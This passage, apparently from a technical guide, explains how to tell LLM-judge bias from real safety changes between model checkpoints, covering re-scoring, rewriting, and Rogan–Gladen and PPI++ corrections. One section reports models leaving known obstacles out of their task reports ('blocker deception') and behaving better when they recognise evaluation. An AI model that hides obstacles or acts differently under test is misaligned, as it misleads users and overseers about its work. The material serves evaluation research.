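The mistakes OpenAI describes are all safe answers that the grader marked as failures. Finding harmful answers that it wrongly passed would require reading a sample of the passes too, and the gap could change again if those mistakes were also more common for one developer's models. OpenAI published no corrected scores, so "most of the gap" is a judgment by people who had read the answers. The review is still good evidence that a style of refusing can look like a weakness in safety. The same thing could happen between two checkpoints if a developer trained the later one to replace flat refusals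 with helpful alternatives.

### GPT-6.2 and unreported obstacles

Not every difference between versions needs this kind of explanation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented two successors to GPT-6 Astra that give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. According to OpenAI's highlights, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, such as a missing file that prevented the model from finishing part of a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls such omissions "blocker deception".

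There is no sign that a grader caused this result. The new models use fewer tokens, though the savings may come mainly from their reasoning and not from their reports. Even if brevity contributed to the omissions, an honesty score should reflect them because they change what the report tells the user. A user who doesn't hear about the missing file will believe that the work is complete. One short sentence would prevent this, so a brief report can be just as honest as a long one.

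The similar results on other tests are harder to interpret because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will behave well more often in the test than in ordinary use, and even a perfect judge would measure only its behaviour in the test. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and therefore takes similar scores as a sign that safety is losing ground. This argument is about how models behave in tests, so it is not evidence that the graders misread these answers.

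### When style is part of the value

Sometimes the developer wants to measure style. Suppose a new checkpoint opens every reply by calling the user's question brilliant. If the rubric covers flattery, a worse score reflects a real change in behaviour, even if the facts in the replies haven't changed. The praise shouldn't affect a score for factual accuracy.

A checkpoint might stop adding a paragraph of moral advice to its refusals. If the rubric is about helping people cause harm, the old and new refusals are equally good, so any change in the score is the judge's error. But a higher score may reflect a real improvement if the rubric is about treating users with respect.

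The rubric determines whether a change in tone belongs in Δθ or in the error rates in the formula. A rubric with a single score for being "safe, respectful and not preachy" can't settle this, because a higher score could mean less harm or just less lecturing. Separate scores avoid the problem if the judge keeps them separate. Feuer and colleagues found a near-perfect correlation between style scores and overall scores, which suggests that it may not.

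The same sentence can be style under one rubric and substance under another. Suppose a user asks how to mix two cleaning products into a poisonous gas to hurt a neighbour. A warning about the fumes doesn't make the instructions less useful for that, so a judge scoring help with deliberate harm should ignore the warning. If another user asks whether the same two products are safe to use together in a small bathroom, the warning is the most important part of the answer.

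## Which tests separate a judge effect from a real change?

Suppose a developer sends the same 1,000 prompts to two checkpoints, and the judged safety score rises from 80% for the old checkpoint to 86% for the new one. The developer has saved the answers and can judge them again in different ways. Four tests help explain the rise, starting with the easiest to run.

| Test | Points to the judge | Points to behaviour |
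|---|---|---|
| Re-run the same judge on the same answers | The gap varies widely from run to run | Nothing, since a stable gap fits both explanations |
| Rewrite both sets of answers in one style | The gap shrinks or disappears | The gap stays about the same |
| Re-score with judges from other families | The gap disappears or changes sign | Every judge finds a similar gap |
| Read the cases whose verdicts changed | Both answers do the same thing for the user | Only one of the answers does harm or misleads |

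### Re-running the judge

A judge's verdict on the same pair of answers can vary quite a lot between runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a pair's verdicts went against its majority verdict, and for 28% of the pairs the figure was above 20%. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run result. Setting the judge's randomness to zero reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it. Both judges are small, old models, and the pairs were deliberately close. The order of the answers also varied between runs, so some of the instability may be position bias.

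Averages are much steadier. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini scored 200 answers per task ten times. The noise was small compared with the full range of model scores, but about as large as the typical gap between models next to each other in the ranking. In the developer's case, a gap that ranges from −1 to 10 points over several runs could be judge noise, but one that stays between 5 and 7 points is not.

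The re-runs also provide a baseline for the other tests. To measure how judges react to reworded prompts, *JudgeSense* (2026) has the judge assess each item twice with each wording, then compares the disagreement between wordings with the disagreement between identical repeats. A developer who rewrites answers needs the same comparison, because some verdicts would have changed even without the rewrite.

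A score gap between checkpoints that stays stable when the judge is re-run can still come from judge bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges that are almost perfectly consistent from run to run but have a severe position bias. Re-running the judge also doesn't capture the randomness in the checkpoints' own answers, which the developer can measure only by sampling new answers.

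### Rewriting both sets of answers

If the new checkpoint scores higher because it sounds warmer, rewriting the old and new answers in the same tone should close the gap. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) used this kind of test on a judge that had trouble grading students' maths solutions. The researchers rewrote 72 solutions that the judge had badly misgraded, putting them in a standard format but keeping the reasoning. The judge still misgraded 88.9% of them, so style was not the main problem. The new format may not explain even the eight that improved, because the researchers had chosen solutions the judge failed on, and grading them again unchanged might have fixed a few by chance.

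A gap between two checkpoints' scores that shrinks after their answers are rewritten is harder to interpret, because the rewriting may have removed a real difference. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essay revisions by people and by GPT-5 mini. The human revisions changed the meaning a little, in various directions, while the model's changed it more and mostly in the same direction, even when the instructions asked for minimal edits. The study measured meaning with sentence embeddings, which probably pick up some style too. But if a rewriter makes both checkpoints' answers more similar in content, a real change in behaviour will look like judge bias.

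Rewriting is especially risky for honesty scores. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), a model told to preserve meaning often added hedges to numbers, turning "30%" into "roughly 30%". An honesty judge may be right to treat those claims differently. Checking the rewrites by hand only partly solves this, because human annotators often disagreed about whether a rewrite had kept the meaning.

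The developer can have the rewriter rephrase some of the old checkpoint's answers in their existing style, then have the judge score them again. If more verdicts change than when the judge re-scores the unaltered answers, the difference gives an estimate of how much the rewriting itself affects the scores.

Another option is to have the models write in the same format. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a prompt meant to stop models from giving confident medical answers without enough information. The prompt made them list the evidence they had and lacked under fixed section labels, and hold back if the evidence was insufficient. Because the judge, GPT-5.4-nano, might have rewarded the labels themselves, two further prompts used the same labels with different instructions.

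| Prompt | Answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 46.7% |
| Labels only | 37.7% |
| Labels, with an instruction to hold back if unsure | 22.9% |
| Labels, with an instruction to commit to an answer | 79.8% |

The unsafe rate ranged from 23% to 80% with the same labels, so the judge was clearly responding to more than the format. The cause of the 9-point drop from the ordinary prompt to the labels alone is less clear. Afrasyab attributes it to more structured reasoning, but the labels may also have biased the judge toward a safe rating, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

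### Why not compare only answers of equal length?

Comparing only answers of similar length, without changing them, can select different kinds of cases from the two checkpoints, because length depends on what the user asked and on what the model did.

In an invented example, two checkpoints each answer 50 blatantly harmful requests and 50 borderline ones. Each handles all the blatant requests and 30 of the borderline ones safely, so each is 80% safe. The old checkpoint refuses blatant requests briefly and discusses borderline ones at length, while the new one mostly does the reverse. The developer keeps only answers under 100 words. For simplicity, suppose that short and long answers to the same type of request are equally safe.

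| | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers to blatant requests | 40 (40 safe) | 10 (10 safe) |
| Short answers to borderline requests | 10 (6 safe) | 40 (24 safe) |
| Safety score for short answers | 92% | 68% |

The new checkpoint looks 24 points less safe, although nothing about its safety has changed and the judge has made no mistakes.

Keeping only prompts where both answers are equally long avoids this mismatch but can discard the cases where the checkpoints differ. In the earlier example of a checkpoint that starts complying with 40 of 100 harmful requests, the equal-length pairs are the 60 requests that both checkpoints refuse, so the comparison would leave out all 40 requests where the behavior changed. Length-controlled win rates keep those cases but can attribute the difference to length, as described earlier. It is safer to group prompts by type before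 looking at the answers, and then compare all the answers within each type.

### Re-scoring with another company's judge

Afrasyab also had Claude Sonnet 5 re-score the main experiment, in which four models each answered 300 questions with the ordinary and the cautious prompt. The cautious prompt reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano as judge and by 13.1 points with Sonnet. Across all 3,534 answers that both judges scored, GPT-5.4-nano alone labeled 1,147 unsafe, and Sonnet alone labeled 15.

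GPT-5.4-nano's unsafe rate was 54 points above Sonnet's for Gemini 3.5 Flash but only about 5 points above for Grok 4.3, so the difference between judges does not cancel out when comparing the two models. In a smaller test with contradictory evidence, the cautious prompt seemed to make Gemini less safe when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge and safer when Sonnet was. Someone using only GPT-5.4-nano could have reported a decline in safety that may not exist.

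*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a similar pattern when comparing models fine-tuned on secure and insecure code. On the same 100 answers, the average difference in alignment scores was in the same direction with both judges, but it was 1.04 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.54 with GPT-4.1 mini.

Changing the judge sometimes changes the scores very little. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how well models recognise and respond to physical risks, replaced GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash as judges of five models' answers. No score moved by more than 1.5 points, although Gemini's scores reordered three models that were already within 1.9 points of each other. The judges had reference answers and fixed criteria, which probably left them less room to disagree than Afrasyab's rubric did.

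Re-scoring can also test whether a judge favours models from its own family. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, gave about 450 transcripts from alignment tests to three judges. Claude Opus 4.5 scored Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models on a five-point scale. The gap was 0.39 with GPT-5.2 as judge and 0.35 with Gemini 3 Pro, so there is no sign that Claude favoured its own family. The judges' overall average scores differed much more, at 4.06 for Claude and 3.43 for GPT-5.2.

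Petrova and Burden also argue that if Claude merely liked the style of Claude models, the other judges would not have found the same lead. That holds only if the other judges don't like the same style, and judges from different companies can share a style preference. In Soumik's tests, the Google, Anthropic and Meta judges all strongly preferred markdown.

Two judges may disagree because they apply the rubric differently. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether six models treated opposing political requests even-handedly. GPT-5 re-graded a sample of the response pairs and agreed with Claude on 92% of them, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other on 85%. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the gap between the two judges was largest for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which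 one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude failed it. A clearer rubric could specify whether such an answer counts as even-handed.

A developer who tries several judges may be tempted to report the one with the most welcome result. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a study of fine-tuned models, set a rule in advance for adopting a new main judge. The new judge's scores had to correlate at 0.9 or more with the earlier judge's, and a specified set of comparisons had to keep the same direction in every training run. The new judge passed, but one finding that two training methods were equivalent held with only two of the three judges.

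### Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it looks

Judges from different companies often make the same mistakes, as the earlier results on juries showed. On a general set of answer pairs, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between leading judges and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. A small open-weight judge may therefore be a more independent check than a leading judge from another company, although it is less accurate.

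Even unanimous verdicts can be wrong fairly often. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together.

Extra judges can also make a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 questions and tested whether ten judges significantly preferred one set of answers. On one type of question, 28% of the samples gave a result that was significant when every vote counted as a separate observation but not when each question counted once. The same applies to repeated runs of one judge, since judging 1,000 prompts five times still gives only 1,000 separate observations.

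### Reading the changed verdicts

The 6-point rise in the developer's test could consist of 90 prompts that went from fail to pass and 30 that went from pass to fail. Someone should read both answers to each of these 120 prompts, without knowing which checkpoint wrote them or what the judge decided. Suppose this reader finds the two answers equally safe in 50 of the 90 apparent improvements and 10 of the 30 apparent declines. That leaves 40 real improvements and 20 real declines, or a rise of 2 points instead of 6.

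This calculation assumes that there was no real change in the other 880 cases. If the judge passes a safe answer from the old checkpoint and a harmful one from the new checkpoint, the verdict does not change. The reader should therefore also check a random sample of the unchanged verdicts.

Afrasyab had physicians read 90 answers, including many on which the two judges disagreed. On all 46 disputed answers that were clear enough to assess, two physicians agreed with Sonnet that the answer was safe. In a separate set of 120 answers, split between the two prompts, most physicians called 6.7% unsafe, while GPT-5.4-nano called 44% unsafe. Even if all the unsafe answers the physicians found came from the ordinary prompt, that prompt's unsafe rate would be about 13%. The cautious prompt could hardly have lowered that rate by the measured 24.7 points, so a drop in false alarms probably accounts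 for much of the gain.

Human readers need checking too. Afrasyab excluded a third physician's labels for the 90 answers because that physician had called 87.8% of them unsafe and given nearly identical reasons for 79 of them, after calling only 5.8% of the other set unsafe. Hiding the checkpoint's name from human readers also doesn't stop them from preferring long answers.

### "Skewed Score": putting the graders in one regression

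If people have scored some answers from both checkpoints, a regression can estimate how much the judge favours one of them. *Skewed Score*, by Dubois and colleagues, describes a family of such regressions for comparing two language models, and the method works equally well for two checkpoints.

The basic version is an ordered logistic model. It places each answer at a point φ on a hidden continuous scale, which a series of cutpoints divides into the scores that graders give. The probability of a score of j or lower is

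P(score ≤ j) = logistic(c_j − φ)

where c_j is the cutpoint between j and the next score up. If the cutpoint between 6 and 7 is at 0, an answer with φ = 1 has a 73% chance of scoring above 6, and one with φ = 1.5 has an 82% chance. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, so the model doesn't assume that going from 5 to 6 means as much as going from 9 to 10.

The position on the hidden scale depends on who graded the answer and which checkpoint wrote it:

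φ = β0 + β1 × grader + β2 × checkpoint + β3(grader, checkpoint)

"Grader" is +1 for the judge and −1 for a human, so the judge's general leniency relative to people is 2β1. "Checkpoint" is +1 for the new one and −1 for the old one, so 2β2 is the difference between checkpoints that all graders share. The grader-by-model interaction, β3, has a separate value for each combination of grader and checkpoint. These values reveal whether the judge favours the new checkpoint relative to human graders:

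favour = [β3(judge, new) − β3(judge, old)] − [β3(human, new) − β3(human, old)]

Here is an invented example with the fitted values of φ. The β1 and β2 terms cancel in the subtraction, so using φ instead of β3 gives the same answer.

| Grader | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Judge | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.8 |

The judge's bias toward the new checkpoint is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. This roughly doubles the odds of a score above any given cutpoint (e^0.7 ≈ 2), on top of the change people saw. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating effects between about −0.18 and 0.18 as negligible.

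A single β3 value is not enough because the data can't separate it from the model's grader and checkpoint terms. The double subtraction avoids this problem.

The model also assumes that every grader uses the same cutpoints, which can be badly wrong. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 81% of GPT-4.1 mini's scores were at the two ends of the scale, compared with 39% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A judge that exaggerates every difference would seem to favour whichever checkpoint is better. And if people and the judge share a preference for the new style, the judge's estimated favouritism is zero.

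For pairwise judging, Dubois and colleagues add a length term. With only two checkpoints, their model reduces to

log-odds of choosing the new answer = a + g(grader) + s(grader) × length difference

Here g is each grader's overall leaning towards the new checkpoint, and s is the grader's slope for length, as in the first section. Suppose the judge's g is 0.6 above the human g when the statistical model omits length, but only 0.1 above when it includes length. Length then statistically accounts for most of the judge's extra leaning. Like length control, this test fails if the new answers are always longer by about the same amount.

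All of the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show how to interpret the coefficients but not how large those coefficients are for real judges.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) fitted a related regression to real verdicts. Four judges from different companies each assessed 200 answers that the four companies' models gave to medical questions with details removed. The regression had terms for each model, each judge, and cases where the judge and model came from the same company. The same-company term was positive, and for GPT-5.5 it was about 10 percentage points. Excluding same-company verdicts changed which model seemed least prone to overconfident answers.

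The p-value for the same-company term was 0.04, the lowest the test could have produced, because there are only 24 ways to pair four judges with four models. The regression included no human verdicts, so it can show whether judges favour their own company's model more than the other judges do, but not whether they favour it more than people would.

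## How does calibration against human labels help, and where does it fail?

Developers can use human labels both to detect that a judge favours one checkpoint and to correct the resulting score. People label a sample of the answers, and the developer uses the judge's mistakes on that sample to estimate how people would have labelled the rest. This is called judge calibration, and it is unrelated to whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

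### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The oldest method comes from epidemiology, where a screening test misses some infected people and flags some healthy ones. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen showed how to work back from the share who test positive to the share who are infected. Lee and colleagues apply their formula to judges. It starts from the equation for the judged score, p, in the first section:

p = (q0 + q1 − 1)θ + (1 − q0)

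Subtracting 1 − q0 from both sides and dividing by q0 + q1 − 1 leaves

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. The developer estimates the judge's sensitivity (q1) and specificity (q0) from the labelled answers.

In the earlier example, two checkpoints are both 80% safe, but the judge scores the old one at 80% and the new one at 86%. Its sensitivity is 0.95 on both, while its specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.50 because the new checkpoint surrounds its unsafe answers with caveats. If people label answers from each checkpoint, the corrected scores are

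old: (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 80%

new: (0.86 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.45 = 80%

and the false gain disappears. But labels are expensive, and a developer who already has some for the old checkpoint may be tempted to reuse its error rates. The new checkpoint's corrected score is then (0.86 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75, which is the 88% mentioned earlier. The formula assumes that the whole 6-point rise is real and that an imperfect judge has shrunk it, so it divides the 6 points by 0.75 and gets 8.

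Fiedler derives the general size of this error. When a developer corrects the new checkpoint's score with the old one's error rates, the result is off by

(θ × Δq1 − (1 − θ) × Δq0) / J_old

where θ is the new checkpoint's true rate and each Δ is the new value minus the old one. Here that is (0 + 0.2 × 0.30) / 0.75 = 0.08. A judge with a J of 0.25 and the same drop in specificity would produce an error of 24 points.

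### How many labels does the correction need?

The corrected score is uncertain because the developer has only a sample of judged answers and a smaller sample of labels. Its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

where n is the number of judged answers, m0 the number of answers that people labelled unsafe, and m1 the number they labelled safe. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this in each direction. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for limited data, such as adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary mistake to each error-rate estimate.

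Judging more answers shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the human labels, so with few labels the interval stays wide however many answers the judge scores. Halving J doubles the interval's width if nothing else changes.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, the judged score is 30%, and the supply of judged answers is unlimited. They estimate that an interval narrower than 0.1 needs about 200 labelled answers, half safe and half unsafe. This case is favourable because the corrected score is (0.3 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0, and they cut off the part of the interval below zero, which narrows it. Even so, putting 100 labels of each kind into their formula gives a width of about 0.13, so 200 looks optimistic. At a judged score of 70%, the same number of labels gives a width of about 0.17.

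Splitting the human labels unevenly between safe and unsafe answers can help. If the judge passes most of a model's answers, sensitivity affects the result more than specificity does, so safe answers should usually get more of the labels. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind to get rough error rates, then choosing the split.

The developer could also ignore the judge and report the share of labelled answers that people called safe. If the judge is right 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe answers, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than this share only when the true share of safe answers is between about 17% and 83%. For a model that answers safely 95% of the time, the judge would have to be right about 96% of the time for the estimate to be more precise. Many safety tests fall in the range where the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than the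 labels alone.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem by starting from the human labels and using the judge only to adjust them. Its refined version, PPI++, estimates the true rate as

human average on labelled answers + λ × (judge's score on unlabelled answers − judge's score on labelled answers)

Suppose the new checkpoint gives 1,000 answers and people label a random 200, calling 78% of them safe. The judge passes 84% of the same 200 and 86.5% of the other 800. The labelled answers therefore seem slightly worse than the rest by chance, so the estimate should go up a little. The weight λ determines how much, and with the judge's error rates on this checkpoint, the best λ is about 0.48. The estimate is then 78 + 0.48 × 2.5 = 79.2%.

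The judge's leniency cancels out because it affects both of the judge's scores, and this works even if the developer doesn't know that caveats cause the leniency. If the judge is useless, the best λ is zero, which leaves only the human average.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when there are two possible labels, such as safe and unsafe, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard estimator can be in large samples. Rogan–Gladen is less precise because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores how many of the labelled answers people called safe. The paper's variance formulas give these expected results for the new checkpoint.

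| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score on 1,000 answers | 86% | ±2.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen, 200 labels | 80% | ±10.6 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 80% | ±5.5 |
| PPI++, 200 labels | 80% | ±4.9 |

The raw score has the narrowest margin of error but is centred on the wrong value. PPI++ improves only slightly on the labels alone because the judge is so poor at detecting this checkpoint's unsafe answers. With 200 labels for the old checkpoint too, the estimated difference between the checkpoints would be about zero, give or take 6.4 points, which is still too imprecise to rule out a real 6-point rise. Halving the margin would take roughly four times as many answers, both labelled and unlabelled.

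On real data the gap between the methods can be larger. Chen, Lu and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes on three pairs of models, each including Claude Opus 4. They treated 10% of the votes, fewer than 50 per pair, as the human labels. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which covers most of the possible range from 0 to 1.

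Rogan–Gladen's one advantage over PPI++ is that it doesn't require the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers being scored. If the labelled set has an unusually high share of unsafe answers, PPI++ gives a biased result, but Rogan–Gladen stays correct as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. Equal error rates are hard to achieve when comparing checkpoints, because a change in style can change them. In the Arena data, GPT-5.2's estimated J was 0.46 when Claude's opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.14 with each of the other two opponents. These estimates are rough because there are so few labels, but they give no reason to assume that J is constant.

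PPI++ can't avoid this by using labels from another model. Fiedler shows that with such labels, the only value of λ that removes the bias is 1/J, which turns PPI++ into Rogan–Gladen.

### A correction that made the comparison worse

Fiedler tested these methods on the biology questions described earlier, where the judges' scores put Gemma 3 behind Qwen 2.5 although Gemma 3 was actually ahead. The task tests correctness, not safety. The judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The answer key supplied the true labels, so human disagreement did not affect the results.

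A third of the 717 questions served as labelled data and the rest as test data. The true difference on the test questions was +0.048 in Gemma 3's favour. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as judge.

| Method | Source of the labels | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | none | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | Qwen only | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
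| Rogan–Gladen, separate | both models | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++ | both models | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |
| PPI++, twice the labels | both models | +0.142 | +0.090 to +0.195 |

Applying Qwen's error rates to both models made the estimate's error more than twice as large, and the interval excluded the true value. Correcting each model separately with Rogan–Gladen gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overshot, and both of its intervals narrowly missed the true value.

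The overshoot may be mostly bad luck in the choice of labelled questions. PPI++ gave nearly the same result with the other judge, Gemma 4 31B (+0.137). Both judges were so poor on Gemma 3's answers that the PPI++ estimate for that model depended mainly on the labels. If Gemma 3 did unusually well on the labelled third, PPI++ would overrate it with any weak judge.

The first PPI++ row used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, so splitting a fixed number of labels between two models was much better than using them all on one.

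### J as a warning sign

Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference in J between them, before trusting any corrected comparison. In biology, Mistral Large's J was 0.29 lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.46, which clearly contradicted the assumption that the judge's error rates were the same for both models.

Sharing a correction can be unsafe even when the difference in J is small. On the maths questions, where the two models were almost tied, the interval for the difference with Mistral Large included zero, yet the shared correction nearly doubled Gemma 3's false deficit, from 0.046 to 0.089. Developers should also compare sensitivity and specificity separately, since both can change while J stays the same.

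The check needs many labels. In the two-checkpoint example, J falls from 0.75 to 0.45. With 200 labels for each checkpoint, the estimated change would be −0.30, give or take about 0.2, so the developer would probably notice it. A drop half that size would often go undetected, and using the old error rates for both checkpoints would still create a false gain of 4 points.

A developer who knows which feature misleads the judge could correct its scores separately for each style of answer. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates for short and long answers, correcting each group, and combining the results. If the judge's errors depend only on whether an unsafe answer contains caveats, the checkpoints could share human labels within the groups with and without caveats. But nobody can be sure of having found every feature that affects the judge's errors.

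There is some evidence that grouping helps. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often Alpaca-7B gives unsafe answers on SafeRLHF, a dataset with human safety labels. Its method estimates the unsafe rate and the judge's error rates together, and keeps the error rates within a range that the labels make plausible. This lowered the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by more than 30% when labels were scarce. The gain from grouping by length or tone could be quite different.

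### Choosing and labelling the answers

To compare two checkpoints, people need to label answers from both. The simplest design is to pick prompts at random and have people label both checkpoints' answers to each one. This makes the estimated difference more precise if the same prompts tend to be hard for both checkpoints. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends this design for paired comparisons, with at least 30 labels for each version of a system. That minimum is low for a safety test because, if 80% of the answers are safe, only about six of the 30 are unsafe, and one unusual answer among them changes the estimated specificity by 17 percentage points.

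The developer should not use the same labels to improve the judge's prompt. Otherwise, the judge may do better on the labelled answers than on the rest, which would make the correction too small. Arawjo compares even informal adjustments, such as reading the disagreements and rewording the prompt, to p-hacking.

Random sampling requires many labels when violations are rare. If 1% of answers are violations, a sample of 200 will include about two violations, and finding 30 would take about 3,000 labels. The developer can label more of the answers that the judge flagged, but then has to weight each label by the number of answers it represents.

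In the earlier example of 10,000 answers with 100 violations, the judge flags 189 answers, 90 of them real violations. Suppose people label all 189, plus a random 400 of the 9,811 answers that the judge passed, and find no violations among the 400. If the labels are used without weights, the judge's estimated pass rate for safe answers is 400 out of 499, or 80%, when the true rate is 99%. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives a safety rate of 122%.

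With weights, the labels establish that there are at least 90 violations, but leave the number the judge missed uncertain. Finding none in 400 is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.75%, which would be 74 missed violations. The true violation rate could therefore be between 0.9% and about 1.6%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Noisy but Valid* that the usual approximations for confidence intervals can be unreliable when failures are rare, and suggest exact methods.

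Labellers shouldn't know which checkpoint wrote an answer or what the judge decided. Shuffling the answers helps, although a distinctive style can still reveal the checkpoint. Labellers also need written instructions for cases where style and content are easy to confuse. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), two annotators labelled answers in random order, with instructions to count discussion of a risk as safe unless the answer recommended the dangerous action or made it seem normal. The automated judges systematically missed that distinction. Both annotators labelled a shared subset of 45 answers and settled their disagreements by discussion.

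People labelling honesty need the same context as a judge, such as the error message showing that a file never loaded, or the model's answers to other prompts if the label concerns what the model believes.

### High agreement can hide a style bias

The apology test showed that a judge can agree with people about as often as other judges do and still respond strongly to style. These are the agreement figures for the two-checkpoint example, assuming the human labels are right.

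| | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all answers | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Safe answers the judge passes | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Unsafe answers the judge catches | 80% | 50% | 65% |

The combined kappa is 0.64, conventionally called "substantial agreement". A developer who reported only that and the 89% would not see that the judge misses half of the new checkpoint's unsafe answers. The bottom row shows this only because it separates the checkpoints.

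Arawjo constructed a similar case with length. A simulated judge compared an ordinary feedback tool with a version that wrote more plainly and briefly. The plain version's true score was 1.5 points higher on a 25-point scale, but the judge rewarded length and scored it 0.08 points lower. The agreement statistic on 15 labelled answers from each version seemed reassuring at 0.83, but PPI++ used the same labels to estimate a gain of 1.43 points. But the correction changed the conclusion in only about 63% of repeated draws, so 15 labels per version were often too few.

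In a second case, Arawjo averaged six language models' scores for 860 real essays on four topics. On a labelled sample, the average had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with trained human raters. The raw averages differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47), so averaging six judges had not removed the bias. After correction, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

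In simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because low random error makes even a small bias statistically significant. With two labels, higher kappa reduced the risk, but in one simulation with a strong bias, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time.

Arawjo suggests instead reporting the squared correlation between judge and human labels, because it shows how many extra labels the judge is worth. The squared correlation is 0.56 for the old checkpoint and 0.27 for the new one. With 1,000 answers, 200 of them labeled by humans, PPI++ would give an estimate about as precise as one from 364 human labels for the old checkpoint, but only 255 for the new one. As a rule of thumb, a judge is worth using if the squared correlation is above 0.4 and not worth using if it is below 0.2. The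 squared correlation measures how useful the judge is after correction, so even a high value doesn't make the judge's raw scores safe to use.

Agreement also varies by subject. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the best judge agreed with people 78% of the time on child sexual abuse material, while every judge was below 60% on self-harm. A developer who checks a judge on a mix of topics and then uses it mainly on self-harm will overestimate its accuracy.

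Human labels may not cover every category. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person sorted 105 answers by the policy that the model seemed to follow and matched the automated label on 68.6% of them (kappa 0.56). That person never used one of the categories, so the check can't show how often the judge misses it. The paper lists this as a limitation and notes that one rater can't show whether different people would agree.

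### When the human labels are wrong

Every correction described here estimates how the labellers would have judged all the answers, so if their labels are wrong, the corrected score will be wrong too.

People often disagree about safety. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) had three people and three language models label 392 HarmBench conversations using the same written definitions. For non-violent crime, the people disagreed with one another at a rate of 301 per 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for the models. For harassment, the rates were 43 for the people and 38 for the models.

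The human annotators sometimes departed from the written standard. Several categories could apply to the same conversation, but annotators tended to choose only one. They might label a fraud case "financial harm" but not "non-violent crime", although it met both definitions. A judge that followed the instructions would look wrong by those labels, and calibration would move its score towards the annotators' mistake. The models' greater consistency doesn't prove they were right, since language models often share errors.

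In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the answers in BeaverTails, another safety dataset. The paper argues that people would probably disagree even more.

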